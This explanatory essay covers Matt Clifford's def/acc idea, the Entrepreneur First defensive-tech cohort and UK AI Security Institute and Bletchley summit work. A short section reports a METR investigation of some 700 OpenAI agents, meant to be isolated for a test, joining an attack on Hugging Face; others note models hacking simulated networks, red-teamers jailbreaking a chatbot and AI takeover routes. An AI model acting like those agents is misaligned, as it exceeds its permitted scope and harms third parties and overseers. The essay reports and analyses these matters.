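# Matt Clifford and Defensive Acceleration: The Argument, the Startup Cohort and the UK Government Work

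## Clifford's argument for defensive acceleration

Matt Clifford is a British entrepreneur and investor who has advised two prime ministers on artificial intelligence. In 2011 he and Alice Bentinck founded Entrepreneur First (EF), a London firm that funds individuals before they have a company or a co-founder. He was its chief executive and is now its non-executive chair. According to his website, he led the design of the government taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, ran the government's negotiations for the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and drew up a national AI plan for it. He was also founding chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds high-risk research. In September 2026 he joined Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and gave up the ARIA post, as Stan reported in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (2026).

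Clifford has promoted def/acc, short for defensive acceleration, the idea that the best answer to dangerous technology is often more technology, of a protective kind. He set it out on 20 May 2024 in a short post on EF's website, *Introducing def/acc at EF* (2024). The post was also a recruitment notice for a small group of founders whom Clifford planned to fund that autumn, and it leaves out several steps of the argument.

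### The essay of May 2024

Clifford writes that almost everything people value is "downstream of scientific and technological progress", and he has spent his career trying to speed up both. But progress sometimes creates dangerous capabilities too. His example is nuclear war, as described in Annie Jacobsen's book *Nuclear War: A Scenario*. A society facing such a capability can "blunt the spear" by banning or regulating the technology, or "strengthen the shield" by building better defences, which is the approach def/acc takes. Clifford says that better missile defence would give Jacobsen's scenario a happy ending within a few pages.

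Clifford extends the point beyond the military to pandemic detection, vaccines and computer security. He denies that technology alone will keep people safe, but argues that "better defensive technology is close to a free lunch", whatever one thinks of regulation or popular movements.

The argument depends mostly on that last step, and simple arithmetic shows its appeal. The harm from a dangerous technology depends on how many attacks happen and how much damage each one does. Regulation mainly reduces the number of attacks, while defence mainly reduces the damage. If a ban halves the attacks and a vaccine halves the damage from each, expected harm falls to a quarter. If the ban fails completely, the vaccine still halves the harm. People who trust regulators and people who despise them can therefore both want the vaccine. But the word "free" also implies that the defence doesn't help attackers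 and that somebody will pay to supply it, and Clifford doesn't argue for either claim.

He then turns to AI, the field he says he knows best, and lists five questions he would like founders to work on. He names no products, so the ones in the right-hand column below are illustrations of possible answers.

| Clifford's question, paraphrased | A product that would answer it |
|---|---|
| What does a world with millions or billions of capable AI agents need in order to go well? | A registry showing whom an agent acts for and how much it may spend, with a switch for the owner to cut it off |
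| What will governments need against terrorists and others who gain much stronger cyber weapons? | A service that searches widely used software for security holes and writes the repairs before attackers find them |
| How can people keep a shared sense of reality amid hostile information? | A browser add-on that attaches readers' corrections to any web page |
| What can preserve or amplify human agency when AI is powerful? | An assistant on the user's own device that works out which state benefits the user can claim |
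| What would prevent, detect or soften another pandemic, natural or engineered? | A sensor that samples the air in a railway station and flags unfamiliar pathogens |

The browser add-on follows Clifford's hint, "Community notes for everything". Community Notes is the system on the social network X that shows a correction only when users from across the political spectrum approve of it. Clifford also predicted, in a podcast interview that Recall's *Matt Clifford* (2024) summarises, that whoever builds the protocol that agents use to transact with each other will own a valuable asset.

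### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a similar proposal two decades earlier. *Existential Risks* (2002) called for "differential technological development", which meant slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. Bostrom argued that bans are imperfect because there are many independent powers, surveillance has limits, and a technology with large commercial potential will probably be developed whatever the law says. An imperfect ban on ozone-destroying chemicals may be good enough, but a single breach that released a self-replicating machine into the natural environment could be fatal. Bostrom thought people could still influence the order in which technologies arrive, and that defences should come first. In biology, he wanted more research on vaccines, sensors and protective gear,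 and he wanted to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, introduced the idea's current names in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He was responding to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a mood among technologists that favoured speeding up technology in general. He shared much of their enthusiasm, arguing that even a decade of delay forgoes enormous benefits and pointing to a century of rising life expectancy. But he thought direction mattered as well as speed, and he proposed d/acc, whose "d" stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential. He sorted defences by what they protect: physical infrastructure, bodies, computers and the public's ability to tell what is true.

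Buterin's case was both political and technical. He argued that places that are easy to defend, such as mountainous Switzerland, can sustain loose and free government, while places that are easy to attack tend to end up ruled by whoever promises protection. He distrusted the many plans to save the world that give a small group "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that it will use that power well.

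Clifford recommends Buterin's essay and another by Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute, whose title he does not give. It is most likely *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), a point-by-point commentary that appeared two days after Buterin's essay. If so, Clifford sent his applicants to sharp criticism of the position he was asking them to build on. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours later pointed listeners to Clifford's programme and essay in its introduction to an interview with Buterin.

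Clifford keeps Buterin's central idea, that some kinds of technology reliably improve the world and others need an antidote, and quotes a passage that makes it. His five questions also cover much of the same ground: disease, cyberattack, misinformation and human agency. But he ends the quotation mid-sentence, after Buterin calls for "active human intention" in choosing directions. The rest of the sentence explains that following the formula of "maximize profit" will not automatically lead to those directions. Clifford may have cut this clause only for length, but it is awkward for an investor who proposes to build defences through startups.

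The larger omission is decentralisation, which is part of Buterin's definition but not Clifford's. One of Clifford's five questions has governments as the customer. Buterin wants tools that protect people without assuming that the good guys are in charge, and Balvi, a fund he has written about with approval, requires the projects it supports to be open source. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin explained that pursuing defence and acceleration without decentralisation is a problem because the central authority is often itself the source of the risk. His example was Covid, where government-funded research may have started the pandemic and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge airborne spread. Clifford never argues for central control, but he does not say who should control defensive technology. This makes def/acc easier to offer to a minister or a venture fund, but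 it leaves Buterin's main worry unanswered.

Buterin's follow-up also makes clear that d/acc does not exclude regulation. He wrote that the most compelling criticism of his first essay came from people in AI safety, who said that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. On that schedule, they argued, accelerating beneficial technology would not be enough without also slowing harmful technology. Buterin conceded that he had offered no specific plan for slowing it, and the follow-up proposed two.

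One plan was legal liability for harm that AI causes, falling first on users but also on the companies that build and deploy the models. He also proposed liability for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks on the way to a catastrophe, which would give every laboratory and data centre a reason to secure its systems. Under the other plan, if liability proved too weak, governments would prepare the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would contain a component that stops them unless it receives three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would authorise every chip, so nobody could keep one army's chips running while switching off the rest.

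Buterin called both measures stopgaps, because in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what a supercomputer does now. They give people time to build defences. That puts d/acc close to Bostrom's original position, which was to slow some technologies and speed up others. By contrast, Clifford's essay presents slowing down as a separate option that other people may or may not favour.

### Is better defence a free lunch?

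Missile defence, Clifford's own opening example, is a hard case for his argument. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting it, partly because a state that can stop a retaliatory strike has less to fear from striking first. Nielsen argues more generally that most technologies are "in some sense dual use", and nuclear powers have often described their arsenals as defensive. The service that hunts for security holes has the same problem, since attackers can use what it finds as readily as defenders can. Buterin replies that blurred boundaries do not invalidate a principle, just as disputes about taxation do not invalidate the concept of freedom. That is fair, and it works well in biology, where defences such as air filters are not used as weapons, but much less well for interceptors and hacking tools. The case for defensive acceleration therefore has to be made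 separately for each technology.

Even a purely protective technology can arrive too late or prove too weak. Bostrom imagined laboratory researchers who can already tell that destructive replicators will be far easier to build than an "immune system" against them. He proposed restricting the underlying technology, by force if necessary, until the defence was in place. Clifford has acknowledged the general worry. According to Recall's summary of the 2024 podcast, he thought AI might help non-state actors in war more than established powers.

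The cyberattacks of 2026 offer some evidence on whether attackers or defenders are winning. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to better ones. The agency also found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This supports the case for def/acc, because it shows that effective defences exist. But it also suggests that defenders need to use known precautions more than they need new ones, and that a new startup helps only if it makes those precautions easier to adopt.

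The finding may also soon be out of date. A week later the AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for the newer one. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. But it had no live defenders, the models ran without their usual safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start, so the result does not show that they could break into a well-staffed company. Even so, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken into the network.

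The extreme version of this worry is what Nielsen calls "recipes for ruin", technologies that could wreck civilisation and are trivial to make once someone knows how. He thinks the only sensible protection against them is not to learn the recipe. Nobody knows whether any exist. Nielsen finds d/acc very sensible if there are none, but otherwise calls it a good start that misses the core problem.

Clean air in a station protects everyone who passes through, including those who contributed nothing. Economists call such things public goods, and markets tend to supply too little of them. Nielsen points out that the makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and suggests that the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times the profit. He complains that d/acc lacks a specific account of how the market has to change.

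Clifford could answer that plenty of defensive technology sells well. A bank buys computer security for itself, and a government can buy pandemic sensors on behalf of everyone. Buterin has experimented with ways for communities to fund public goods without a central planner, and his liability rule would create customers by making insecurity expensive. These are good replies, but most of them depend on government, because defences that protect everybody at once usually need the state to pay for them or to make others pay. Clifford had offered the free lunch to readers whatever they believed about regulation.

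The remaining objection is that a developer's own AI system could be the danger, rather than a criminal who has got hold of it. None of Clifford's five questions is about how to make such a system behave, though the one about agents comes nearest. Buterin admitted in 2023 that his list of defences did not address superintelligence, which he called "the big elephant in the room". His optimism drew on problems like London's smog and the ozone layer, which people repaired after the damage had begun. That method works only if people survive the first failure. Builders can also misjudge what they have built. Nielsen opened *Which Future?* (2026), a talk on superintelligence, with the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the 6 its designers expected.

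By 2025 Buterin had a better answer. An AI that tried to seize power would probably do it by breaking into computers, releasing a disease or manipulating people, and defences against human attackers would also hinder an AI using any of these methods. An incident in July 2026 shows both the strength and the limit of this argument. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the independent evaluator METR, describes how about 700 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated for a test, joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stronger defences at Hugging Face might have kept them out, but only OpenAI, not a company selling protection to others, could have fixed the agents' willingness to attack. External defences also become less useful as the AI they face grows more capable, which is why Buterin wanted a way to pause as well.

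### What Clifford has said since

The emphasis of Clifford's stated views has shifted since 2024, but he has not openly reversed them. He repeated the essay's position in the July 2024 podcast. According to Recall's summary, he said that technological progress is not inevitably good and that defensive technologies must reduce the risk of powerful tools in the wrong hands. He also criticised the European Union's approach to AI regulation for stifling innovation.

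The term def/acc does not appear in two later interviews with Clifford. In Cosmos Institute's *What Will You Build For*, from his time as ARIA's chair, he named three core beliefs: that powerful AI is the most important transition of his lifetime, that Britain can be a force for good, and that the two may be deeply connected. He wants as many people as possible to live in abundance with "real freedom to shape the course of their lives". Asked what the technology world gets wrong, he named the assumption that people simply are their incentives and that bad outcomes are therefore inevitable. He said that virtue is real and that the right choices can bend very powerful forces. This view resembles Buterin's "active human intention", though Clifford puts more faith in character than in the design of institutions.

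He also said that his taste for permissionless, bottom-up action, which he traces to Friedrich Hayek, is tempered by Elizabeth Anderson's warnings that private power, like public power, can threaten freedom. He said his thinking on technological sovereignty was shaped by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's work on "weaponised interdependence", the use of choke points in a network to coerce those who depend on it. Buterin had used the same phrase in 2023 about individuals at the mercy of centralised software. Some of the missing decentralisation thus returns in Clifford's later thinking, applied to countries rather than individuals.

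By April 2026, the concentration of power and wealth in AI was a prominent concern for Clifford. He said in the BBC's *Going for Growth* (2026) that it worried him, and argued that Britain needs some successful AI companies of its own to have bargaining power and a say in decisions. Most of the interview was about economic growth and getting British firms to adopt AI quickly. He complained that the country gives up any upside to protect itself from every downside, referring mainly to planning rules and other vetoes. He still did not want to hold back the leading AI developers, saying "I don't think the right thing is to try and stop" them. The protection he emphasised was national ownership and a capable state, and he hardly mentioned defensive products.

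In the same conversation, he asked whether anyone wants a very small number of private American companies to determine the course of AI entirely, and four months later he joined one of them. His website now describes def/acc as the name for an EF programme he ran in 2024, for founders building companies that "make a future with powerful AI go well". This is much looser than his original definition, which was technology to protect people from the biggest threats they face, including nuclear war and pandemics.

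## The 2024 defensive technology cohort at Entrepreneur First

Clifford's essay invited founders to apply for a programme that began in London in September 2024. The essay left open whether people would start companies to build protective technology and whether anyone would pay for the products. The programme's results provide some evidence on both questions.

### How EF makes a company

EF starts with individuals, usually technical people, who often arrive without an idea, whereas most venture investors wait for a company to come to them. Sifted's *Entrepreneurs First CEO Alice Bentinck* (2025) likened the format to a cross between the dating show Love Island and the American startup programme Y Combinator, and reported that EF had paired nearly 500 founding teams.

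During the first 12 weeks, participants receive a stipend for living costs while they try out co-founders and ideas. About 80 percent find both within eight weeks, according to Entrepreneurs First. Participants then pitch to an investment committee, and those it turns down keep the stipend and give up no shares. Funded teams spend another 12 weeks building a first version of the product and looking for customers, then present to outside investors at a demo day.

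Clifford offered def/acc teams the same terms as any other EF company. EF would pay $125,000 for 8 percent, which values the company at $125,000 ÷ 0.08, or about $1.56 million. It would invest a further $125,000 through a SAFE ("simple agreement for future equity"). The holder of a SAFE pays now and receives shares later, normally when the company first sells shares at a negotiated price. Many SAFEs have a cap, the highest valuation at which the money converts into shares, so a lower cap gives the investor a larger stake. The SAFE for the second $125,000 has no cap, but it has a "most favoured nation" clause, which lets EF adopt the better terms of any SAFE the company later gives another investor.

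The company might next raise $1 million from another investor on a SAFE with a $10 million post-money cap. A post-money cap already includes the money raised through SAFEs, so the investor's share would be the investment divided by the cap, or 10 percent. The holder of EF's second SAFE could then claim the same cap, which would give it 1.25 percent for its $125,000. A $5 million cap would give it 2.5 percent. If the company never issues another SAFE, the $125,000 converts at the price of the first share sale.

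Under Entrepreneurs First's current published terms, other SAFEs do not reduce its 8 percent stake, so the founders absorb that dilution. A later sale of new shares dilutes everyone. The table continues the example with a sale of 20 percent of the company at a valuation above the cap, and leaves out any shares set aside for employees.

| Holder | Before the share sale | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | 80.75% | 64.6% |
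| First $125,000 | 8% | 6.4% |
| Second $125,000 | 1.25% | 1% |
| Later SAFE investor, $1 million | 10% | 8% |
| Buyers of the new shares | none | 20% |

EF and a partner, Transpose Platform, now provide the second $125,000, and only to teams that move to San Francisco. In 2024 Clifford described the move as optional and did not tie the money to it.

With these numbers, EF has a reason to favour products with large markets. If it puts $125,000 into each of ten companies and nine fail, the tenth has to be worth about $19.5 million for a 6.4 percent stake to recover the $1.25 million. The required value is higher after counting stipends, staff and further dilution, and a fund's backers expect much more than their money back. On this model, a good defensive product with a handful of small customers is a poor investment even if it protects many people.

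### What Clifford changed for def/acc

Clifford had handed the chief executive's job to Bentinck in late 2023, but he ran this programme personally and promised to advise every team it funded. He also relaxed EF's usual rule of taking only people without a company. A very small number of existing teams could join, and they would get the investment at the start instead of after 12 weeks.

He planned a launch event on 30 May with Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Five other well-known people had, in Clifford's words, "agreed to get involved":

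- Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google
- Kate Bingham, who had chaired the UK's Vaccine Taskforce
- Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic
- Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND and a former national security official
- Patrick Vallance, formerly the government's chief scientific adviser

The choice made sense for companies whose first customers might be a health ministry, an army or an AI laboratory, because a founder with no track record struggles to get a meeting at any of them. But Clifford published the names before the cohort started, and he didn't say how much time each person would give. There is no public account of what they did afterward.

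Microsoft became the cohort's exclusive cloud partner and offered up to $350,000 in credits for Azure, its cloud computing service. It did not make clear whether that limit applied to each company or to the whole cohort. Its notice about the credits also described def/acc more broadly than Clifford had, adding "the preservation of democratic values and open institutions" to its aims. This addition restores some of the political content of Buterin's d/acc.

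### Which companies came out of it

EF does not appear to have published a list of the cohort's companies or an evaluation of the programme. Two EF interns, Prince and Josh, wrote in 2025 that the cohort created companies building defensive technologies, but they didn't name them.

Four EF companies from 2024 and 2025 have a protective purpose: HelmGuard, Mutable Tactics, Parakeet Security and Asymmetric Security. EF's pages about them do not mention def/acc. The first three pitched at the April 2025 demo day, which fits a September start, but EF's other programmes used the same demo day, and the published pitches include AI for making video advertisements and managing holiday lets. Asymmetric was founded in 2025, which makes a link to the cohort less likely but does not rule it out. The four companies are therefore evidence of what EF funds in this area, but they may not have come from Clifford's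 programme.

HelmGuard has raised the most money. John Daley, a former executive at the data company Palantir, and Jack Miller founded it in 2024. At the demo day it was presented as "the first cybersecurity superintelligence platform", with pilots at financial firms. The description was more modest by the time of its $7.3 million seed round, which VCBacked's *Entrepreneurs First's Software Portfolio* dates to September 2026. In *HelmGuard Raises $7.3 Million for Agentic GRC and Security*, Arghire describes software that gathers evidence about a client's risks and checks whether the client's controls and suppliers meet the required standards. Daley wants to extend it to supervise the AI agents that clients use for other work.

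This is very different from stopping terrorists with cyber weapons, but it may still be useful, since the National Cyber Security Centre's findings suggest that defenders mostly need help using precautions they already know. It is unknown whether HelmGuard's customers suffer fewer break-ins.

Parakeet Security protects AI systems that talk, such as automated telephone agents. Its founders are audio researchers, some from the Amazon teams behind Alexa, according to CyberSecTools, a directory of security products. At the demo day, the company reported six pilots, nine partnerships to develop the product with customers, and possible deals worth $250,000. It does not seem to have announced a funding round since.

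Asymmetric Security investigates computer break-ins after they happen. Alexis Carlier, who had led AI security programmes at RAND, founded it with Zainab Ali Majid, an experienced investigator of corporate breaches. Its AI agents collect records from email accounts and cloud services, reconstruct what the attacker did, and pass difficult cases to people. The company raised $4.2 million in a round led by Susa Ventures, as Arghire reported in *Asymmetric Security Emerges From Stealth With $4.2 Million in Funding*. It first investigated fraud committed through hijacked business email, and Entrepreneur First advertises the company's investigations as half the price of other firms'.

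Mutable Tactics makes software for teams of military drones. Colin MacLeod, a former British Army officer, and the robotics researcher Enrique Muñoz de Cote founded it in 2024. It raised $2.1 million in March 2026 in a round led by Seraphim Space. EF and the UK government's National Security Strategic Investment Fund also invested. The company planned to test the software with two European governments.

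All four companies sell to businesses or armed forces, and none works on pandemics or misinformation, two of the five problems in Clifford's essay. This fits Nielsen's point about public goods, but four companies are too few to prove it, and the unpublished list may include other companies.

EF also encourages its companies to register in the United States, and the three at the demo day had done so. Bentinck defended the policy to Sifted, saying that Britain gains from successful "British founders, not British companies". That defence is hard to reconcile with Clifford's 2026 argument that Britain needs its own AI companies to have any bargaining power.

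### Is drone software defensive?

Mutable Tactics is the hardest of the four to classify. Today one operator usually flies one drone, which limits how many an army can use at once. According to Tech.eu's *British defence tech outfit Mutable Tactics raises over $2M in pre-seed round*, the company's software takes a commander's instructions and divides the work among a mixed group of drones, which can carry on when they lose contact with the operator. FounderLodge's profile *Mutable Tactics* lists "Increased Combat Effectiveness" first among the benefits, followed by fewer soldiers in exposed positions.

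There is a good case for calling some of this defensive. The company beat 75 other teams, including large arms manufacturers, in a Danish-Ukrainian competition for stopping enemy drones. But if anything that helps Ukraine's army counted as defensive because the country is resisting an invasion, artillery would count too, and def/acc would mean little more than arming one's own side.

A more useful test is whether a technology favours the defender once both sides have it. Vaccines clearly pass. Mutable's software may not, because jamming the radio link is one of the cheapest ways to stop a drone, and drones that work without the link are much harder to jam. Working without the link would also help interceptors keep working when an attacker jams them, so the overall effect depends on which side gains more. A system built only to bring down drones could pass the test. General software for coordinating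 drones looks more like an ordinary military technology, which may be worth having but could also help attackers.

Carlier applies a similar test to Asymmetric's work. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI-Pilled Cyber Defense*, a podcast from February 2026, the host summarises his argument that people who specialise in investigating break-ins do not tend to become outstanding hackers, so training AI on such investigations might improve defence more than attack. This is a better argument than an appeal to good intentions because someone could check it. However, the evidence so far is about human careers. An AI that learns which traces give intruders away might also learn how to avoid leaving them, and nobody will know how much that matters until someone tests a model on both tasks.

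### The AI security hackathon

EF returned to the subject in 2025 with a one-day competition in London, initiated by the interns Prince and Josh. James Richards, who had been the contact for the def/acc cohort, told Prince to do something ambitious in the last two weeks of the internship. The interns began organising before they had EF's permission, and EF wasn't going to spend much on the event. Its co-host, BlueDot Impact, paid for most of it, and Workshop Labs and Geodesic Research were sponsors.

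More than 160 people registered for the hackathon. The organisers were looking for possible founders, so they interviewed the most promising applicants and admitted about 30. Clifford gave the opening talk. A dozen teams then worked for 12 hours on projects that had to contribute to AI safety or security and be able to grow into businesses large enough for venture investors. The event page, Entrepreneurs First's *AI Security Hackathon*, suggested tools for detecting faked voices, testing models and confining AI agents to a restricted part of a computer. The judges considered only whether the core of each project worked, and three teams shared £2,000.

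The hosts and sponsors were pleased enough to plan another hackathon for 22 November. A hackathon lasts a day and comes with no stipend or investment, so neither event was a second def/acc cohort. In 2024 Microsoft had invited people to register for "future cohorts", but Clifford's website mentions only that year's programme, and EF appears not to have run another under the def/acc name.

### Can startups reduce extreme risk?

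Some people in AI safety doubted from the start that the cohort would help with the dangers that worry them most. In *AI Safety & Entrepreneurship*, a wiki page on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, Chris Leong expected def/acc to produce a wide variety of companies. Some might reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation). Others might make autonomous weapons or diagnostic medical software, which would generally not increase that risk but might not reduce it either. Leong still listed the programme as an option for founders.

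The prediction was fair. Besides Mutable Tactics, the April 2025 demo day included ChronosDx, which makes a chip for detecting diseases. Faster diagnosis protects people, but so does most of medicine, and if def/acc covers all of medicine, investors can no longer use the label to decide what to fund.

Prince and Josh take the opposite view, though not in response to Leong. They argue that impact is magnitude multiplied by direction, and that people in AI safety think hard about direction but neglect magnitude. Charities can grow only as fast as donors allow, while startups can draw on far more capital. Existing safety organisations also cannot expand quickly enough to employ everyone who wants to work in the field. Prince and Josh think safety researchers would make good founders because they were ambitious and curious enough to choose an obscure subject.

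Prince and Josh's formula supports Leong's argument as much as their own. If a company does nothing to reduce extreme risk, it will still do nothing at a hundred times the size, and if it does harm, growth makes the harm worse. Prince and Josh concede that it is tough to keep the profit motive in line with safety. They could enforce both of their hackathon's conditions because they were the judges. After a company takes investment, its shareholders will notice if it stops growing, but they have no comparable reason to notice if it stops reducing risk.

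Asymmetric is the best evidence for their side. Carlier considers the theft of AI model weights, the files that contain a trained model, one of the most consequential security risks facing the West. Few customers would pay a new company to prevent that, but many pay to have an email fraud investigated. According to The Cognitive Revolution, off-the-shelf models already reach 90 percent accuracy on many investigative tasks, and Asymmetric is using its paid cases to gather the data needed to close the gap. It hopes to move on to attacks by nation states. If it does, ordinary customers will have funded a defence against an extreme risk that a charity would have needed donations to build. It may never take on those attacks if email fraud stays more profitable.

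It is also uncertain how much of this needed a special programme. According to headlines beside Arghire's report on HelmGuard, two other companies that protect AI systems, HiddenLayer and Alice, raised $100 million and $140 million respectively. HelmGuard, Asymmetric and Mutable Tactics raised a total of $13.6 million in the rounds described here. Investors were already funding AI security on a large scale, so a def/acc programme would probably add most in areas they avoid, such as pandemic detection.

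## The Bletchley summit, the AI Safety Institute and ARIA

A year before he wrote about def/acc, Clifford said that one kind of protection, research on alignment (getting AI models to do what people intend), was "undersupplied by the market" (Warnock, 2023, *UK government should have intervened in DeepMind, says EF’s Matt Clifford*). He thought it might be a good use of public money. By then he was chairing ARIA and advising ministers on AI. Over the next eight months he helped to set up a government body that tests AI models and an international summit on their dangers.

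### From taskforce to institute

In early 2023 the government asked Clifford to help work out which AI capabilities the British public sector should own rather than just have access to. He was sceptical of a state-built rival to OpenAI, partly because the best researchers could already earn seven-figure salaries. But he also told Warnock that a country that only regulates AI ends up with the values of whoever builds it, and that governments underrate what they can achieve as a new technology's first customer.

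In March ministers announced the Foundation Model Taskforce, and in April they promised it an initial £100 million. Foundation models are large models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that people can adapt to many tasks. As well as working on safety, the taskforce would build national capabilities and spread the technology across the economy, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. The money would go into infrastructure and public service procurement. Clifford was to advise on the taskforce's development until ministers found a chair.

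In June the government chose Ian Hogarth, another technology investor, to lead the taskforce. Safety research before the summit was now a key focus, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Clifford says on his website that he led the taskforce's design work. But the plan that ministers published while Clifford was advising them went well beyond testing models for danger, and Hogarth built the testing team.

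When Hogarth arrived, the science department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Eleven weeks later, in September, the team took the name Frontier AI Taskforce and reported that its members had more than 50 years of such experience in total (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). By the end of October, Hogarth (2023) put the total at 150 years. These totals are less impressive than they sound, since ten people with five years each would make 50. By then, Clifford was formally vice-chair of an advisory board whose members included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

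At the summit in November the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. A week later an MP asked Clifford why he wasn't going to work there. He replied that he had "patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders", according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He went back to EF. The government renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and gave it a stronger focus on security risks, according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025).

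The AI Security Institute (AISI) now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. According to its website, it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. They test leading models before and after release, and study whether models could help with cyberattacks, manipulate people or escape human control. Much of this work consists of attacking the models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax, then turning to their own algorithm when it refused.

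AISI's tests of cyber skills have become much harder since the spring. In April 2026 a model became the first to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built tougher networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, as it explains in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. By December GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the hardest of them on all 12 attempts. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

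The test was easier than attacking a well-staffed company, but the speed of the change since April matters more than the exact success rate to a government deciding how fast to secure its own networks. It also helps that the company selling the model didn't do the measuring.

### Ten weeks to a summit

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, promised an AI safety summit, and on 10 August the government appointed Clifford and Jonathan Black to prepare it. Clifford took a sabbatical from EF. Black was a former deputy national security adviser who had represented Britain in G7 and G20 talks. In *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations*, the government described Clifford as one of the only people from the private sector to get this kind of diplomatic job, and said the role was separate from his position at ARIA.

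Little about the summit had been settled by the day of the appointment. A briefing that day from the law firm Akin Gump, *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), listed the open questions, including the date, what the summit was supposed to produce, whether civil society would have a place and whether China could attend. Clifford worked on the summit for ten weeks and spent two more handing over.

The government decided early that talks on governing AI would not be credible unless China was invited, though some members of Sunak's own party disliked the idea. Clifford went to Beijing with colleagues. A few months after the summit he told ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter about China and technology, that it had felt like "pushing on an open door". At the Beijing Academy of AI, researchers presented much the same worries as their Western counterparts, including AI that copies itself and AI that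 helps people make biological or chemical weapons. The negotiators could therefore begin with a shared list of dangers. The host, Jordan Schneider, was not surprised by the similarity, because he thought the Chinese discussion had grown out of the Western one.

The summit on 1 and 2 November produced three main agreements:

| Agreement | Who took part | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union | A common description of frontier AI and its risks, and a resolve to cooperate on research and policy |
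| Statement on safety testing | Ten countries, without China, the European Union and nine AI companies | Plans to test new models before and after release and to work towards shared standards |
| Scientific report | The 28 countries | Experts chaired by Bengio would summarise the evidence before the next summit, without making recommendations |

Neither the Bletchley declaration nor the companies' testing arrangement was binding. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the declaration was not a treaty, and that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away" from the arrangement the next day. He believed they had entered into it in good faith.

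But he also described the testing arrangement more strongly than its text supports. He told the MPs that the companies had agreed to work with governments on testing their next models for the most extreme risks before release, and that the day-two statement showed them agreeing to provide access. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, and the governments set out plans. The document contains no promise of access to any particular model, no deadline, and no provision for what should happen if a model fails. Three leading companies had made firmer commitments separately over the summer, when they promised the taskforce access, but officials were still negotiating the details.

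Clifford told the MPs that this access had to match what the developer planned to offer users. If the public would use a model through a chatbot, testers could use a chatbot too. If customers would be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data, testers had to try that as well, because somebody might train it on dangerous material. If the developer planned to release the whole model, testers needed all of it. The companies also had to keep the testers' questions out of any future version, since the questions could help an attacker.

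### A thin layer and a thick one

Schneider suggested to Clifford that Bletchley had been an easy case, because governments readily agree that a new technology is important but find it much harder to accept limits on it. Clifford said "I think that's fair", then distinguished a global layer of agreement, which was always going to be "thin", from one among Western countries that was "quite thick and getting thicker".

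On the second day, ministers from all the countries, including China, discussed the scientific report, while Sunak met separately with a smaller group of governments and the companies to discuss testing. Clifford told MPs that the separation did not reflect any disagreement with Beijing. Testing for national security risks is intrusive, Britain and China do not cooperate broadly on security, and Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve customers in each other's markets.

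The last of these reasons has weakened, because people in any country can download a model once its developer publishes the weights. The AI Security Institute has since tested two such Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It needs no agreement with Beijing to do this, but it can test the models this way only after they have become available to everyone else.

Clifford defended the thin layer on grounds of timing. In late 2023, he argued, China felt behind in AI and American chip export restrictions appeared to be working, so China had a reason to talk. By the time of the ChinaTalk interview, Huawei's chips were improving, and he doubted that even the declaration would have been possible six months after the summit. He hoped that some agreed written language would help when relations worsened. He also thought the summit had encouraged "track two" dialogue, meaning unofficial contact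 between academics and other experts. This is a modest claim, and it would be hard to show that any later agreement depended on it.

Open models were one subject the summit left unresolved. Clifford complained to ChinaTalk that the two sides of the debate talk past each other because they don't say which threat they have in mind. People who worry about hidden flaws want as many people as possible to inspect a system, as happens with Linux. Those who worry about terrorists using a powerful model see its open release as an irreversible mistake. Clifford called both positions reasonable on their own terms, but he was sceptical of companies that present openness as a principle. He said that "open is a great strategy when you're behind", and that Meta's Llama 2 would have been completely unremarkable had it not been open.

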